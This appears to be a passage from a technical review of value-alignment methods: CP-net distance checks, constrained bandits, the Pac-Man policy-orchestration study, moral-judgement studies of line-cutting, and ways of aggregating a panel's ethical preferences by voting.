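Rewards never exceed 1, so when $\sigma$ is below 0.5, even a forbidden option with the full reward scores less than an allowed option with none. The usual objection to such a function, that a large enough benefit always outweighs a violation, therefore does not apply in this range. The rule is absolute as long as the predictions are accurate, and any violations come from mistakes in learning. Above 0.5, a large enough gain in reward does outweigh a violation. At 0.75, the program breaks the rule whenever doing so raises the reward by more than 1/3. This fits the film results, in which violations are absent or rare up to 0.5 and then rise steeply.

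The blend's weight also applies to every decision, while the network threshold applies once to the preferences as a whole. P4 passes the threshold and then files false records without another check. With the blend at 0.25, a false record that earns the full reward scores 0.25 and a truthful one that earns nothing scores 0.75, so the agent files a truthful record on each trip. The blend is safer in this respect, but like a filter, it gives no ethical guidance when every option is forbidden.

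The theory behind the bandit does use a distance. Balakrishnan and colleagues proved an upper limit on the reward the program misses, and they report that this limit returns to the ordinary one for such programs when the learned constraints and the reward-seeking policy are close. Closeness between ethics and preferences therefore predicts how little reward the program loses by obeying, which seems a better use for it than as a reason to stop checking.

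### Pac-Man and the choice between two policies

In driving and most other activities, earlier choices limit later ones, whereas one recommendation doesn't affect the next. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, extended the approach to sequences of decisions, using the game Pac-Man. The player collects dots and avoids ghosts, but after eating a special pellet can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The ethical constraint was not to eat ghosts.

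The program learned two policies, or complete ways of playing. The first maximises the score and came from ordinary reinforcement learning. For the second, the program inferred rewards that would explain 100 demonstrations of play that avoided eating ghosts, then trained on those rewards. The demonstrations came from another program, which made a random move 3 per cent of the time to imitate human error. A contextual bandit, the *orchestrator*, then chose which policy made each move.

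The score-maximising policy averaged 1,676 points. The constrained policy averaged 1,269, out of a possible 1,370 or so without eating ghosts, and ate only 0.03 ghosts per game. However, the inferred rewards made eating a ghost about four times as bad as losing the game, while the program that gave the demonstrations made it at most twice as bad. The inferred rewards reproduced the behaviour but not the priorities behind it, as one would expect if many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

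With a moderate weight on the constraint, the orchestrator learned to use the score-maximising policy while no ghost was edible and to switch to the constrained policy when one became edible. Anyone watching could see which policy was in use, which is what Noothigattu and colleagues mean by calling the system interpretable, though the policies themselves may still be opaque. The orchestrator's task was also easy, because its only input apart from a constant was the distance to the nearest edible ghost. The designers had in effect given it an input that showed when a violation was possible, and outside a game it may be that nobody knows which input would do that.

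The orchestrator's weight, $\lambda$, runs from 0 (score alone) to 1 (constraint alone). Up to 0.215 the program ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. This looks like a threshold, and its position depends on the scoring. After rescaling, the inferred penalty for eating a ghost is about 930 points. If we count only the immediate effect, eating one stops being worthwhile when $930\lambda = 200(1-\lambda)$, or at $\lambda = 0.18$, fairly near the observed value. If ghosts were worth 400 points instead of 200, the same calculation would give 0.30. A weight of 0.25 would then stop the program from eating ghosts under the old scoring but allow it under the new one, even though the ethics hadn't changed. A network threshold doesn't depend on the units of reward in this way, but it does depend on the number of features.

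Later work has reused this test. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) replaced the demonstrations with explicit norms that require Pac-Man to be "benevolent", and Pac-Man again ate no ghosts. The program trained on demonstrations learned to avoid whatever its demonstrator avoided, and would have learned to avoid cherries just as readily. Calling its constrained policy "ethical", which *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) remarks one might be tempted to do, would therefore claim too much.

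### Value learning in 2025 and 2026

The experiments with films and Pac-Man are eight years old. Current methods usually learn several values at once and represent people's disagreements. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (AAMAS 2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues separate what a value means from how much it matters. They assume that a society largely agrees on the meaning of a value such as safety, while groups within it give that value different weights. People compare two courses of action, first on each value and then overall. From these comparisons, the algorithm learns a reward for each value, divides people into a small number of groups, and learns a policy for each group.

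The paper measures the disagreement between two rankings by the share of compared pairs that they order differently, much like a normalised Kendall tau distance. It takes a small distance to show that the learned model represents the people well, whereas Rossi and colleagues use distance to decide whether an agent may act on its preferences.

In a simulated fire, rescuers balanced professional practice against saving lives at all costs. The learned value systems matched the overall preferences of 15 artificial agents on about 97 per cent of test comparisons, although the algorithm usually found four groups and the designers had built in five. In a simulated driving task with 28 agents and three values, it matched about 91 per cent of overall preferences but only 75 per cent of judgements about comfort. Results varied between runs. All the agents were artificial and answered according to fixed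 weights, so these figures don't show how well the method would work with people who answer inconsistently.

Each group's value system is a weighted sum, so a large enough gain in one value can make up for a loss in another. The designers mention context-dependent value systems as future work, though CP-nets already offer a version of them. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* instead ranks the values strictly and includes the agent's own objective among them, as "achievement". Ethical values ranked above achievement therefore take absolute priority over it, but this design doesn't keep the agent's preferences separate from ethics.

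*Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) is closest to the original idea of measuring a distance between an agent and an ethical standard. Bontempi argues that human and artificial values can be aligned only if there is a common space with a metric, and proposes to represent an agent's way of deciding as a vector in that space. Many human values, such as a patient's life and the cost of treatment, have no common unit, so he infers their weights from what people accept. For example, if a medical system offers a treatment whenever the chance of success exceeds 10 per cent, this reasoning implies that someone who accepts the system values a success at about ten times the cost.

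The inference assumes that a strategy people accept is the best one by their own criteria. But people may accept a system for other reasons, such as their hospital offering no alternative or their not knowing how the system decides. By the same reasoning, a company that tolerates false records must have values that favour them. CP-nets need no inferred weight, because they can leave such options unranked.

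Language models could make the questioning much less tedious. A brief literature search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that uses one to elicit a CP-net, but two papers do something similar. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) used a language model to learn what bidders in an auction want by talking to them. The best version reached approximately efficient results with a fifth of the queries that a classical method needed. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025), students describe in their own words which courses they want, and a model answers comparison questions for them. The CP-net learners use the same kind of question, so a model could in principle answer all 135 from a page of text.

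The answers would need checking. In the course experiments, direct prompting often gave inaccurate answers, particularly when the text was long and covered many courses. A structured step-by-step procedure reduced the errors, and models have improved since early 2025. Occasional errors do little harm to a student asking about a course, but in an ethical network they can add arrows that nobody intended. Neither paper deals with ethical priorities, and none of the learning methods described here applies a distance check to an agent built on a language model.

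## Do people's moral judgements fit this model?

After testing their distance measures on random networks, some of the same researchers asked people when it is acceptable to cut in line (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022, *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*). Everyone should wait their turn, but it is easy to think of exceptions. For example, a customer who drops his soup spoon can probably ask for a new one without waiting again.

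### Twenty-five reasons to cut in line

The researchers recruited 407 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. They randomly assigned each person to scenarios about a line at a deli (12 scenarios), for a single bathroom (7) or at airport security (6). Each scenario gave someone's reason for cutting the line, and participants answered yes or no to whether cutting was acceptable.

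Participants also answered seven evaluation questions about each scenario. In five, they judged how much better or worse off cutting would leave the first, middle and last person in line, the whole line, and the person who cut. In another, they considered how people would fare if everyone in that situation cut. Awad and colleagues call this way of thinking *universalisation* and connect it with contractualism, the family of moral theories based on what people could agree to. In the last question, participants judged how likely the scenario was.

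| Line | Reason for cutting | Judged acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Deli | Diabetic who urgently needs sugar | 89% |
| Deli | Dropped spoon | 85% |
| Deli | Refill of tap water | 56% |
| Deli | Very hungry after a 24-hour medical fast | 31% |
| Deli | Wants a sandwich | 21% |
| Bathroom | About to vomit | 86% |
| Bathroom | May have left a jacket inside | 80% |
| Bathroom | Friend is near the front | 27% |
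| Airport | Flight leaves in 20 minutes | 59% |
| Airport | Left a jacket at the check-in counter | 50% |
| Airport | Flight leaves in 3 hours | 19% |

These percentages combine figures from the paper's appendix. The appendix doesn't label the figures, but they match the paper's chart only if they are the shares of respondents who answered no. They also correspond to 400 respondents, so they seem to include people who failed the attention check.

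A majority accepted cutting in 15 of the 25 scenarios. Awad and colleagues reject a refined rule, that you may cut unless you want the main service the line provides, because it agrees with the majority in only 13 scenarios. For instance, the rule forbids the diabetic from cutting the deli line, since the diabetic wants to buy something, but the majority accepted it.

They take the graded results as the first hint that people weren't applying a simple rule. This is weak evidence, because the results would also be graded if each person applied a different simple rule. Comparing the same people's answers gives stronger evidence. At the deli, 116 of 131 people accepted the diabetic's request and 103 refused the sandwich buyer's, so at least 88 did both, which means most people there treated the rule as having exceptions.

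### What predicted an acceptable exception?

The universalisation rating correlated most strongly with the verdicts. People were more likely to accept cutting in line when they thought things would go well if everyone in that situation did it. The ratings of harm to the people waiting also predicted the verdicts.

The benefit to the person cutting seemed to matter little. In each scenario, Awad and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by their rating on a question and compared the groups' verdicts. For universalisation, 62 of about 150 comparisons were statistically significant. For the cutter's welfare, 17 were significant, compared with the seven or eight expected by chance. The researchers concluded that people generally weren't thinking about the benefit to the cutter.

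The differences between scenarios suggest that need does matter. The diabetic and the fasting customer both want to buy food, and would presumably hold up the line about equally, but 89 per cent accepted the diabetic's request and 31 per cent the fasting customer's. Need is the obvious difference between them. The statistical test doesn't detect its effect because it compares people who rated the same scenario differently, and nearly everyone may agree that the diabetic's need is great.

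People were also stricter at the airport than at the deli or the bathroom. But the test compared four reasons from each place, and the reasons differed between places, so it can't isolate the effect of the airport. The closest match is the forgotten jacket, which 80 per cent accepted as a reason at the bathroom and 50 per cent at the airport.

Awad and colleagues interpret the results with a *dual-process* theory, in which people follow rules by fast, automatic thinking and use slower deliberation to decide when to override them. But the same people gave both the ratings and the verdicts, and someone who has already decided that cutting is fine may then rate the harm as small. Half the participants gave their ratings first and half gave their verdicts first, and the order made no significant difference in any scenario. Awad and colleagues conjecture that people had already evaluated the consequences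 before giving a verdict, but the result is equally compatible with people deciding first and rating the consequences to match.

### Why the researchers extended CP-nets

An ordinary CP-net has a preference about every feature, but someone whom a stranger asks for a place in line doesn't choose where the line is or why the stranger is in a hurry. Awad and colleagues illustrate the problem with John, who is first in line. At the airport he always prefers to refuse. Elsewhere he prefers to let the person cut if he is on time and to refuse if he is late. He also prefers being on time. Write $a$ for the airport and $a'$ for elsewhere, $t$ for on time and $t'$ for late, and $c$ for letting the person cut and $c'$ for refusing. John's preferences are

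$$t \succ t' \qquad a: c' \succ c \qquad a't: c \succ c' \qquad a't': c' \succ c$$

The table for the place is empty, so the order splits into two parts with no comparisons between them. Elsewhere, the outcomes form a chain:

$$a'tc \succ a'tc' \succ a't'c' \succ a't'c$$

At the airport, $atc'$ is best and $at'c$ is worst, and the other two outcomes are incomparable.

The version of CP-nets they use also allows indifference, and they sometimes describe John as indifferent between the places. The two places must be incomparable instead, because indifference would make his preferences inconsistent in the same way as the driver's indifference between the tunnel and the ring road.

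Empty tables still leave no room for reasoning about the situation. Awad and colleagues therefore define *SEP-nets* (Scenarios, Evaluation and Preferences), which have three kinds of variable:

- *Scenario variables* describe the situation. They have no parents and no preferences.
- *Evaluation variables* hold estimates, such as the harm to the line, which can depend on the scenario and on other estimates.
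- *Preference variables* have ordinary preference tables and can depend on anything.

An SEP-net ranks two outcomes only if they have the same scenario and the same correctly computed estimates. An SEP-net with only preference variables is an ordinary CP-net. An arrow straight from the scenario to the preference represents fast thinking, and a path through an evaluation variable represents deliberation.

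In John's case, place and time both become scenario variables. In each of the four resulting situations, the net ranks his two options, letting the person cut in line and refusing. If he is late for work, the best outcome is to refuse. In the ordinary network, the best outcome would have included being on time.

### Was the model fitted or only illustrated?

In 2022, Awad and colleagues used the data only to illustrate the model. They used significance tests to decide which arrows to draw, leaving out the one from the cutter's welfare to the verdict, and made no predictions. The journal version, *When is it acceptable to break the rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2024), added a prediction test.

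The simpler of its two fitted models, SEP-Table, has a look-up table for each reason and evaluation question. The table divides the ratings into four ranges and records whether most people in each range said yes or no. To predict someone's verdict, the program looks up six of their ratings and takes the majority answer. For example, if four of a participant's six ratings for the tap-water scenario fall in ranges where most people accepted cutting, the program predicts yes. If the six split evenly, it predicts the most common answer for that location, which is yes at the deli and no at the airport, according to the appendix figures.

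Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) give the accuracy figures in a conference summary of the paper. They trained each model on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating the process five times. The other version, SEP-SVM, replaces the look-up tables with support vector machines, a standard classification method.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Single support vector machine | 71.2% |
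| Vorace (100 neural networks) | 71.7% |
| Random forest | 76.5% |
| SEP-SVM | 78.3% |
| XGBoost | 78.7% |
| SEP-Table | 78.7% |

The new model's best version only ties with XGBoost, a widely used method that was run on its default settings, despite the claim in the abstracts that the model outperforms standard machine learning methods. SEP-Table trains faster than XGBoost, taking 22 milliseconds compared with 109.

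The comparison does not include an ordinary CP-net. With one table row per scenario, an ordinary CP-net could at best give the majority's answer every time. Based on the appendix figures, that would be right for about 72 per cent of judgements. Knowing how each person evaluated the scenario therefore adds about seven percentage points to the accuracy.

The test doesn't show that the model can handle a new exception. Each of its look-up tables covers one reason, so it has none for a twenty-sixth reason. Yet Awad and colleagues began by observing that people can judge cases they have never seen. A better test would hold back entire scenarios and predict people's judgements of them from the evaluations alone. The data behind *When is it acceptable to break the rules?* are public, so other researchers could run this test.

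The good fit is also weak support for CP-nets as models of morality. The line-cutting data involve only one preference variable, with two values, so they include no pairs of outcomes in which each is better on a different feature. The distance measures depend on how CP-nets treat such pairs.

### Speed against safety

Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Making Human-Like Moral Decisions*, studied a sequence of choices in which people could trade one aim against another. An agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while trying to avoid forbidden squares, moves and colours. In the simulations, the agent lost 4 points for each straight move and 50 for breaking a constraint, so it lost fewer points by taking a detour of up to twelve straight moves than by breaking a constraint.

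The agent has two policies, one that only seeks the goal and one that also counts the constraints. It combines them using *multi-alternative decision field theory*, a psychological model of deliberation. At each step, the agent attends to only one policy, chosen at random according to fixed weights. It scores each option by its advantage over the average of the others and adds the score to that option's running total, which fades by about a tenth per step. Similar options also reduce each other's totals slightly.

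The researchers explain the model with a student choosing lunch. In this case the two things to attend to are taste and health:

| | Salad | Burrito | Vegetable pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating for taste | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Rating for health | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Total after attending to taste | −2.5 | 3.5 | −1 |
| Total after then attending to health | 0.79 | 0.15 | −0.82 |

The student would pick the burrito after one step and the salad after two. Because attention shifts at random, the same student may choose differently on another day.

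A weighted average of the two policies is simpler but can't reproduce some human choices. Suppose one policy picks three moves with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the other with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Any weighted average gives the middle move a probability of 1/3, so it is never more likely than both of the others, although people often prefer such compromises.

To compare the agent with people, the researchers surveyed 185 participants on Mechanical Turk. Each question showed a choice of roads, labelled with scores for speed and safety, and corresponded to one of the grid's 81 squares. About 21 people answered for each square. The researchers then generated 200 "human" routes by sampling from these answers one square at a time.

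The agent's routes were closest to the human ones with a weight of 0.2 on reaching the goal and 0.8 on the constraints. At those weights, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.262. At every setting, the deliberation model matched people better than the weighted average did. The researchers conclude that participants cared substantially more about safety than about arriving quickly, and that their agent "faithfully" mimics people.

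The second conclusion goes too far. The divergence can't exceed 0.69 or 1, depending on the logarithm used, so 0.262 is a sizeable difference. The paper also doesn't report how far two halves of the human sample would differ, which would show how much of the gap is noise. Nobody travelled the routes, and each one combines answers from different people. The best weights might therefore look much the same whether everyone compromised or four-fifths of participants always put safety first and the rest always chose speed.

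The survey is also only indirect evidence about breaking rules, because participants saw a low safety score where the agent faced a constraint. They may have traded speed against safety without thinking that a rule applied.

### What exceptions do to the two-network method

Suppose a designer writes the ethical network for the line-cutting scenarios so that refusal is better in all 25. Awad and colleagues leave a distance between SEP-nets to future work, but KTD can still be used if outcomes from different scenarios stay unranked, so that each scenario contributes one pair. Someone who agrees with the majority every time reverses 15 of the 25 pairs and is at a distance of 0.6, twice the threshold of 0.3 used for the delivery agent. Someone who would refuse every request, even the diabetic's, is at a distance of zero and passes.

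The designer can write exceptions into the ethical network's tables, but only those somebody has thought of. A table that lists 25 reasons has no row for a customer who has just smelled gas. More general features, such as urgency and delay, would cover some new cases, but only those that differ in the listed features.

Simply allowing exceptions wouldn't work either. P4, the company that falsifies records after slow, lawful trips, also follows a rule with an exception, and its table has the same form as John's. Only the ethical network distinguishes the two, so it must already contain the acceptable exceptions.

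Evaluation variables can cover cases that nobody foresaw. An ethical network could permit a breach when nobody would be worse off if everyone in that situation did the same. But somebody has to estimate whether anyone would be worse off, and if the company's own program does this, an optimistic estimate can turn any breach into an acceptable exception.

### Predicting judgements and being right

Awad and colleagues describe their study as descriptive ethics, which concerns what people think is right or wrong, not what is. The difference affects how to score a model. Of the 131 people at the deli, 15 would not let the diabetic cut the line. A model built to predict people's judgements should predict those refusals, but an agent meant to act well has no reason to copy them. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar raise the related concern that testing whether language models match human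 judgements may not adequately assess the models' moral reasoning.

People's judgements may also be less settled than a fixed network implies. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a qualitative study of decisions about who should receive a kidney, some participants changed their stated opinions, and some of their strategies were hard to express as decision rules. A literature search found no 2025 or 2026 replication of the line-cutting or grid study.

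Predicting people accurately is still useful. Loreggia and colleagues want machines to warn people who are about to do something unethical. To do that, a program has to predict bad choices as well as good ones, and it needs a separate standard for which choices are bad.

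## Whose ethical principles go into the network?

In the two-network procedure, somebody has to supply the ethical network, which serves as that separate standard. Rossi and Mattei raise four questions about this but leave them open: who chooses the principles, whether human values suit machines, what a system should do if it works in several cultures, and how its principles can keep up when a community's ethics change. They suggest that scientific associations discuss these questions with other disciplines, and they want affected communities to have a voice, for example through consumer associations and civil society groups.

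It matters who writes the ethical network because the procedure only checks whether preferences are close enough to the network it is given. The delivery company's original preferences, P1, are far from the ethical network E, but they would be at distance zero from an "ethical" network that the company wrote for itself. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) makes a similar point about AI alignment in general. It treats alignment as a governance question about whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

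### Machines, cultures and change

Human values may not suit machines. Rossi and Mattei point out that machines have abilities that people lack, and don't have feelings such as guilt or empathy, which do much to keep people's behaviour ethical. Townspeople might forgive a driver who occasionally rounds off a delivery time, trusting the driver's conscience to prevent anything worse. The delivery agent has no conscience, and every van in the fleet runs the same network, so an inaccuracy tolerated in one van would be repeated thousands of times. A designer could reasonably hold the vans to a stricter standard than townspeople apply to drivers, in which case a survey of what people accept from each other would not be enough to write the network.

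Some cultural differences are easy to represent. If a duty depends on where the van is, the designer can add a feature for the place and make it a parent of the other features. This makes the tables larger, but nobody has to compromise. Differences are harder to handle when people with different standards are involved in the same delivery, because a feature for the place can't settle whether the sender's or the recipient's standards should apply.

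Changes in ethical principles over time are partly a practical problem. Because the two models are separate, a designer can replace the ethical network without changing the preferences, but must then measure the distance again. Suppose the school closes, and the town now wants vans to use the short street because they pollute less. Reversing the duty about the route reduces the KTD between P1 and the ethical network from 0.625 to 0.375. At a threshold of 0.4, the company now passes and its van speeds, although the duty to keep to the speed limit hasn't changed.

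Knowing when to revise the principles is harder. Rossi notes that people change their moral attitudes through social interaction, and the vans will be part of that interaction. If a town asks its residents every year what vans ought to do, the answers may drift towards what the vans already do. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) survey the field and conclude that value alignment is an ongoing process, in which people and autonomous agents must also balance different groups' conflicting demands.

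### Voting on one feature at a time

If several people should have a say, each can write a network. Suppose the van carries medicines, and a panel consists of a parent, a nurse and a pharmacist. The parent's network is E. The nurse also wants the van to avoid the school, but thinks it should hurry on the long detour because patients are waiting. The pharmacist wants the short route, driven at a legal speed, but agrees with the nurse that the van should hurry if it takes the detour. All three want truthful records.

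| Member | Route | Speed on the detour | Speed on the school street | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | detour | legal | legal | $rsd$ |
| Nurse | detour | illegal | legal | $rs'd$ |
| Pharmacist | school street | illegal | legal | $r'sd$ |

A vote on whole outcomes gives a three-way tie. Twenty features would produce about a million outcomes, and perhaps no two members would agree. Loreggia and colleagues therefore use *sequential voting*. The members vote on one feature at a time, in an order consistent with the arrows in every member's network, and treat the earlier results as fixed.

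The panel votes on the route first, and the detour wins by two to one. It then votes on the speed for a van on the detour. The nurse and the pharmacist outvote the parent, so the van should speed. The vote on the record is unanimous. The winner is $rs'd$, the nurse's best outcome.

This result depends on the conditions in the tables. If each member voted for the values in their own best outcome, the pharmacist would vote for a legal speed, assuming the van takes the school street, and $rsd$ would win. In sequential voting, the pharmacist instead votes on the speed for the route the van will take.

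Like O-CPD, sequential voting needs a shared order of features, because each vote depends on the values already chosen for a feature's parents. If several orders suit everyone, they all give the same result, so sequential voting avoids the arbitrary choice of order that affects O-CPD.

The method also works best when every feature has two values. Suppose seven members choose between a slow, a legal and an illegal speed under *plurality* voting, in which the value that the most members rank first wins. Three members rank the illegal speed first, two the legal one and two the slow one. The illegal speed wins even if the other four members rank it last. With two values, plurality is the same as majority rule, apart from ties.

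### The nearest consensus

One reason to accept the result of such a vote comes from a part of voting theory called *distance rationalisability*. A voting rule is distance rationalisable if it always picks the winner of the nearest consensus, which is the set of rankings most similar to the members' own in which the members agree. The distance between two sets is the total of how much each member's ranking would have to change.

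Loreggia and colleagues claim that sequential plurality has this property under O-CPD for three kinds of consensus. In *strong unanimity*, all members have the same network. In *unanimity*, all members have the same best outcome, and in *majority* consensus, more than half do. The claims assume two-valued features and a shared order, and the paper only sketches the proofs.

The claim for strong unanimity holds. Each table row on which a member must give way adds a fixed number of swaps to the total, so the total is smallest when every row follows the majority. Sequential voting uses the same majority rows. For the medicine panel, the nearest consensus is the nurse's network. Adopting it takes 4 swaps for the parent and 16 for the pharmacist, out of a possible 28 each. That is 20 swaps in total, compared with 24 for adopting the parent's network. The nurse's network also ranks $rs'd$ first,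 as the vote did.

The claim for unanimity appears to be false. In one counterexample, eleven members vote only on route and speed. They prefer the detour by six to five. On the detour they prefer a legal speed by six to five, and on the school street they all want a legal speed. Sequential voting therefore picks the detour at a legal speed. To make that everyone's best outcome, five members must change their minds about the route, at 4 swaps each, and five about speed on the detour, at 1 swap each, for a total of 25 swaps. To make the school street at a legal speed everyone's best outcome, six members must change their minds about the route, for a total of 24 swaps, and nobody has to change their mind about speed. The nearest consensus is therefore on the school street. The proof sketch describes how to reach agreement on the voting winner, but doesn't rule out that agreement on another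 outcome would take fewer swaps. The claim does hold for networks without arrows.

Loreggia and colleagues call the majority consensus claim "true by design", because the nearest set of networks is the one the members started with. This assumes that a majority already agrees on the best outcome, but all three members of the medicine panel disagree about it. Two members would put $rs'd$ first if the parent changed one row, or $rsd$ first if the nurse changed one row. Each change takes 4 swaps, so the winner of the vote ties with another outcome.

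Strong unanimity is the most useful of the three here because the two-network procedure requires a whole ethical network, not just a winning outcome. But the nearest consensus network is only a fair summary of what the members wrote, so it will be wrong wherever most of them are wrong.

### A network that nobody wrote

The majority network can also be too large to use. Suppose each of 21 members makes the duty to file a truthful record depend on a different feature. Together they write only 42 rows, but the majority's view depends on all 21 features, so the combined table has about two million rows.

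Ali, Ogundare and colleagues (2025), in *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets*, study a way around this problem. For each member, they count the pairs of outcomes that differ in one feature and that the member and the combined network rank in opposite ways. The disagreement is the total over all members. No fast method can always find the network with the least disagreement, since that network may be exponentially large. Their shortcut is to take, for each feature separately, the table of whichever member disagrees least with the others. In general, this produces at most twice the minimum disagreement. They prove that the bound falls to 4/3 of the minimum if every feature has at most one parent, as in tree-shaped networks.

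A small example reaches that limit. Three members decide when the van must report a trip to the town. One says always, one says only if it used the school street, and one says only if it broke the speed limit. At least two members want a report in every case except a lawful trip by the detour, so the majority rule is to report every trip on which the van breached a duty. Across the four combinations of route and speed, this rule disagrees with the members 3 times in total, while any one member's own rule disagrees with the other two 4 times.

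Nobody proposed the majority rule, but it seems more sensible than any of the three proposals. In other cases, a panel might prefer a table that at least one person has thought through and can defend. The shortcut only partly provides this, because it may take the speed table from one member and the route table from another. If the members share no feature order, the chosen tables may form a cycle even though no member's network has one.

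If they do share an order, the 4/3 guarantee also applies to O-CPD. O-CPD weights every disagreement about a feature by the same number, which depends only on how many features come later, so a bound that holds for each feature also holds for the weighted total.

All these methods need members who can write a network. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that instead learns a model of society's preferences from people's choices. For each dilemma, the system combines the learned preferences as if people were voting on that case. For dilemmas involving autonomous vehicles, the researchers used data from 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine website.

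This approach reaches far more people than a panel can, handles dilemmas that nobody has voted on, and doesn't need an order of features. But the votes are the model's predictions, so nobody can point to the row on which they lost, the way the parent on the medicine panel can. The result also directly determines the action, so a designer who wanted to use this approach in the two-network procedure would need a ranking of all the outcomes. The designer would still have to justify treating visitors to a website as the relevant society.

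### Who can be outvoted?

So far the panel has voted on the ethical network itself. But groups often vote on what to do, and the designer then has to decide where ethics enters. Greene and colleagues ask whether ethical principles could be the preferences of an extra "dummy" agent or need different treatment. They also consider constraints that limit the vote to acceptable outcomes. Rossi's 2016 scheme feeds the members' preferences and ethical orderings, their shared principles, and a social ethics ordering into one voting rule, but Rossi doesn't say how the rule should weigh them.

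The position of ethics in the vote makes a difference. Suppose three managers vote on a delivery, feature by feature. Two have the preferences in P1, and the third agrees with E.

| Where ethics enters | Result | Who or what can lose the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | $r's'd$ | the third manager |
| In each manager's ranking, where one of the first two thinks speeding is wrong and lets that override the preference | $r'sd$ | any manager's conscience |
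| As a fourth voter with network E | ties on route and speed | E itself, if all three managers disagree with it |
| As a limit that forbids speeding past the school | $r'sd$ if the managers vote on the route first, $rs'd$ if they vote on speed first | only wishes that the limit doesn't protect |

Making E a fourth voter conflicts with Greene and colleagues' own aim that preferences should not override ethical principles. Giving E more votes doesn't help much. With three votes, E only ties when all three managers oppose it, and with four it always wins, so the managers' votes don't count. A limit protects a principle while still letting their votes count on everything else.

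People also have to set the limit, though, and if they vote on it, a minority can lose at that stage. Suppose each of three panel members defends a different duty in E and would reverse the other two. The panel then rejects every duty by two votes to one. The majority network's best outcome is $r's'd'$, in which the van speeds past the school and files a false record. This is the worst outcome in E, even though each duty had a defender on the panel. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work showing that sequential voting can produce paradoxes, which the members can avoid if all their networks have the same graph. The three networks here have the same graph, since none has any arrows, but that doesn't prevent this result.

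The panel could instead adopt every duty that at least one member defends, which gives $rsd$. But any member could then impose a private scruple on everyone. The panel might compromise between this rule and majority rule by requiring unanimity to drop a duty that the law already recognises and a majority to add a new one. Choosing among these rules requires a judgement about whose objections count, which the CP-nets cannot settle.

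The children at the school don't vote in any of these arrangements, so they depend on others to defend the duties that protect them. Wider participation would help, but Li warns that well-resourced groups may dominate the discussion and that some communities lack the means to take part.

### Are values the same as preferences?

A more basic objection is that rankings cannot express what people value, however fairly a panel combines them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call the dominant approach to alignment "preferentist" because it treats preferences as an adequate representation of human values.

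Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, looked for this assumption in 94 papers on value alignment. Most of the papers leave values undefined and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in, which risks reducing complex, culturally situated ideas to binary choices. The researchers had expected papers about value alignment to engage with human values. Because so few did, they added a question about it to their scoring scheme.

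The review is less informative about CP-nets than about language models. The researchers started from papers that cite one of four influential works, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles. They then kept frequently cited papers that treat values as a central concern. Given this selection, it isn't surprising that the papers rely on preferences.

In one respect, the objection doesn't apply to the two-network procedure, which keeps ethics apart from preferences and never assumes that satisfying the company's wants is the same as acting well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with normative standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected have agreed on. An ethical network for delivery vans, written by a panel, could be such a standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also name CP-nets as one way to avoid assuming that preferences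 are complete.

The objection does apply in another respect, because the ethical network still has the form of a preference ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list the meaning of values as a separate problem, and they don't offer CP-nets as a remedy for it. People form preferences for reasons, which a CP-net omits. One town may want truthful records because it values honesty, and another because insurers demand them. Their networks are identical, so the distance between them is zero. If the insurers stop checking, only the second town has a reason to change its network, but neither network shows this. The case for two models was that a single ranking loses the reason for an option's position, but the ethical network loses it too.

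Li makes a related point about *thick* concepts such as "cruel" or "honest", which both describe and judge an act. E doesn't specify whether a record that rounds the arrival time to the nearest quarter-hour is false. Whoever defined the feature decided that. Two panel members can therefore agree on every row and still disagree about what the van should do. A vote on the rows won't reveal the disagreement, so a panel would have to discuss the definitions first.

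Combining the rankings of different groups causes further losses. In Li's example, nurses in a hospital may focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while physicians focus on diagnosis and treatment. Pooling their preferences can hide this difference. On a panel of twelve nurses and five physicians, the nurses could outvote the physicians on every disputed row, including those about diagnosis. Separate ethical networks for the two roles would keep the difference, and CP-nets make that easy.

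Rossi and Mattei answer the complaint that they write ethics in the language of preferences. They argue that ethics and preferences are both priority orderings over possible decisions, and that orderings are easier to compare and combine when they share a formalism. They present this as a reasonable conjecture, and they also want systems that can mix formalisms.

The reply is right that using two CP-nets is convenient, because O-CPD and I-CPD are fast when they can compare two sets of tables. But a comparison requires only two rankings of the same outcomes, which needn't come from CP-nets. Suppose the ethical model is the single rule "never file a false record". It ranks each of the four truthful outcomes above each of the four false ones, which makes 16 pairs. P1 reverses none of these pairs, while P2, the company that always prefers false records, reverses 9. Counting the pairs would be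 slow with many features, so a shared formalism saves time.

It can also make the comparison worse. P4, the company whose agent falsifies the record of every ordinary trip, reverses only 1 of the 19 pairs that E ranks, so it looked almost perfectly ethical. But it reverses 4 of the 16 pairs that the rule ranks, because the rule puts honesty above route and speed. No CP-net over these three features can put honesty above route and speed and also keep E's duties about them.
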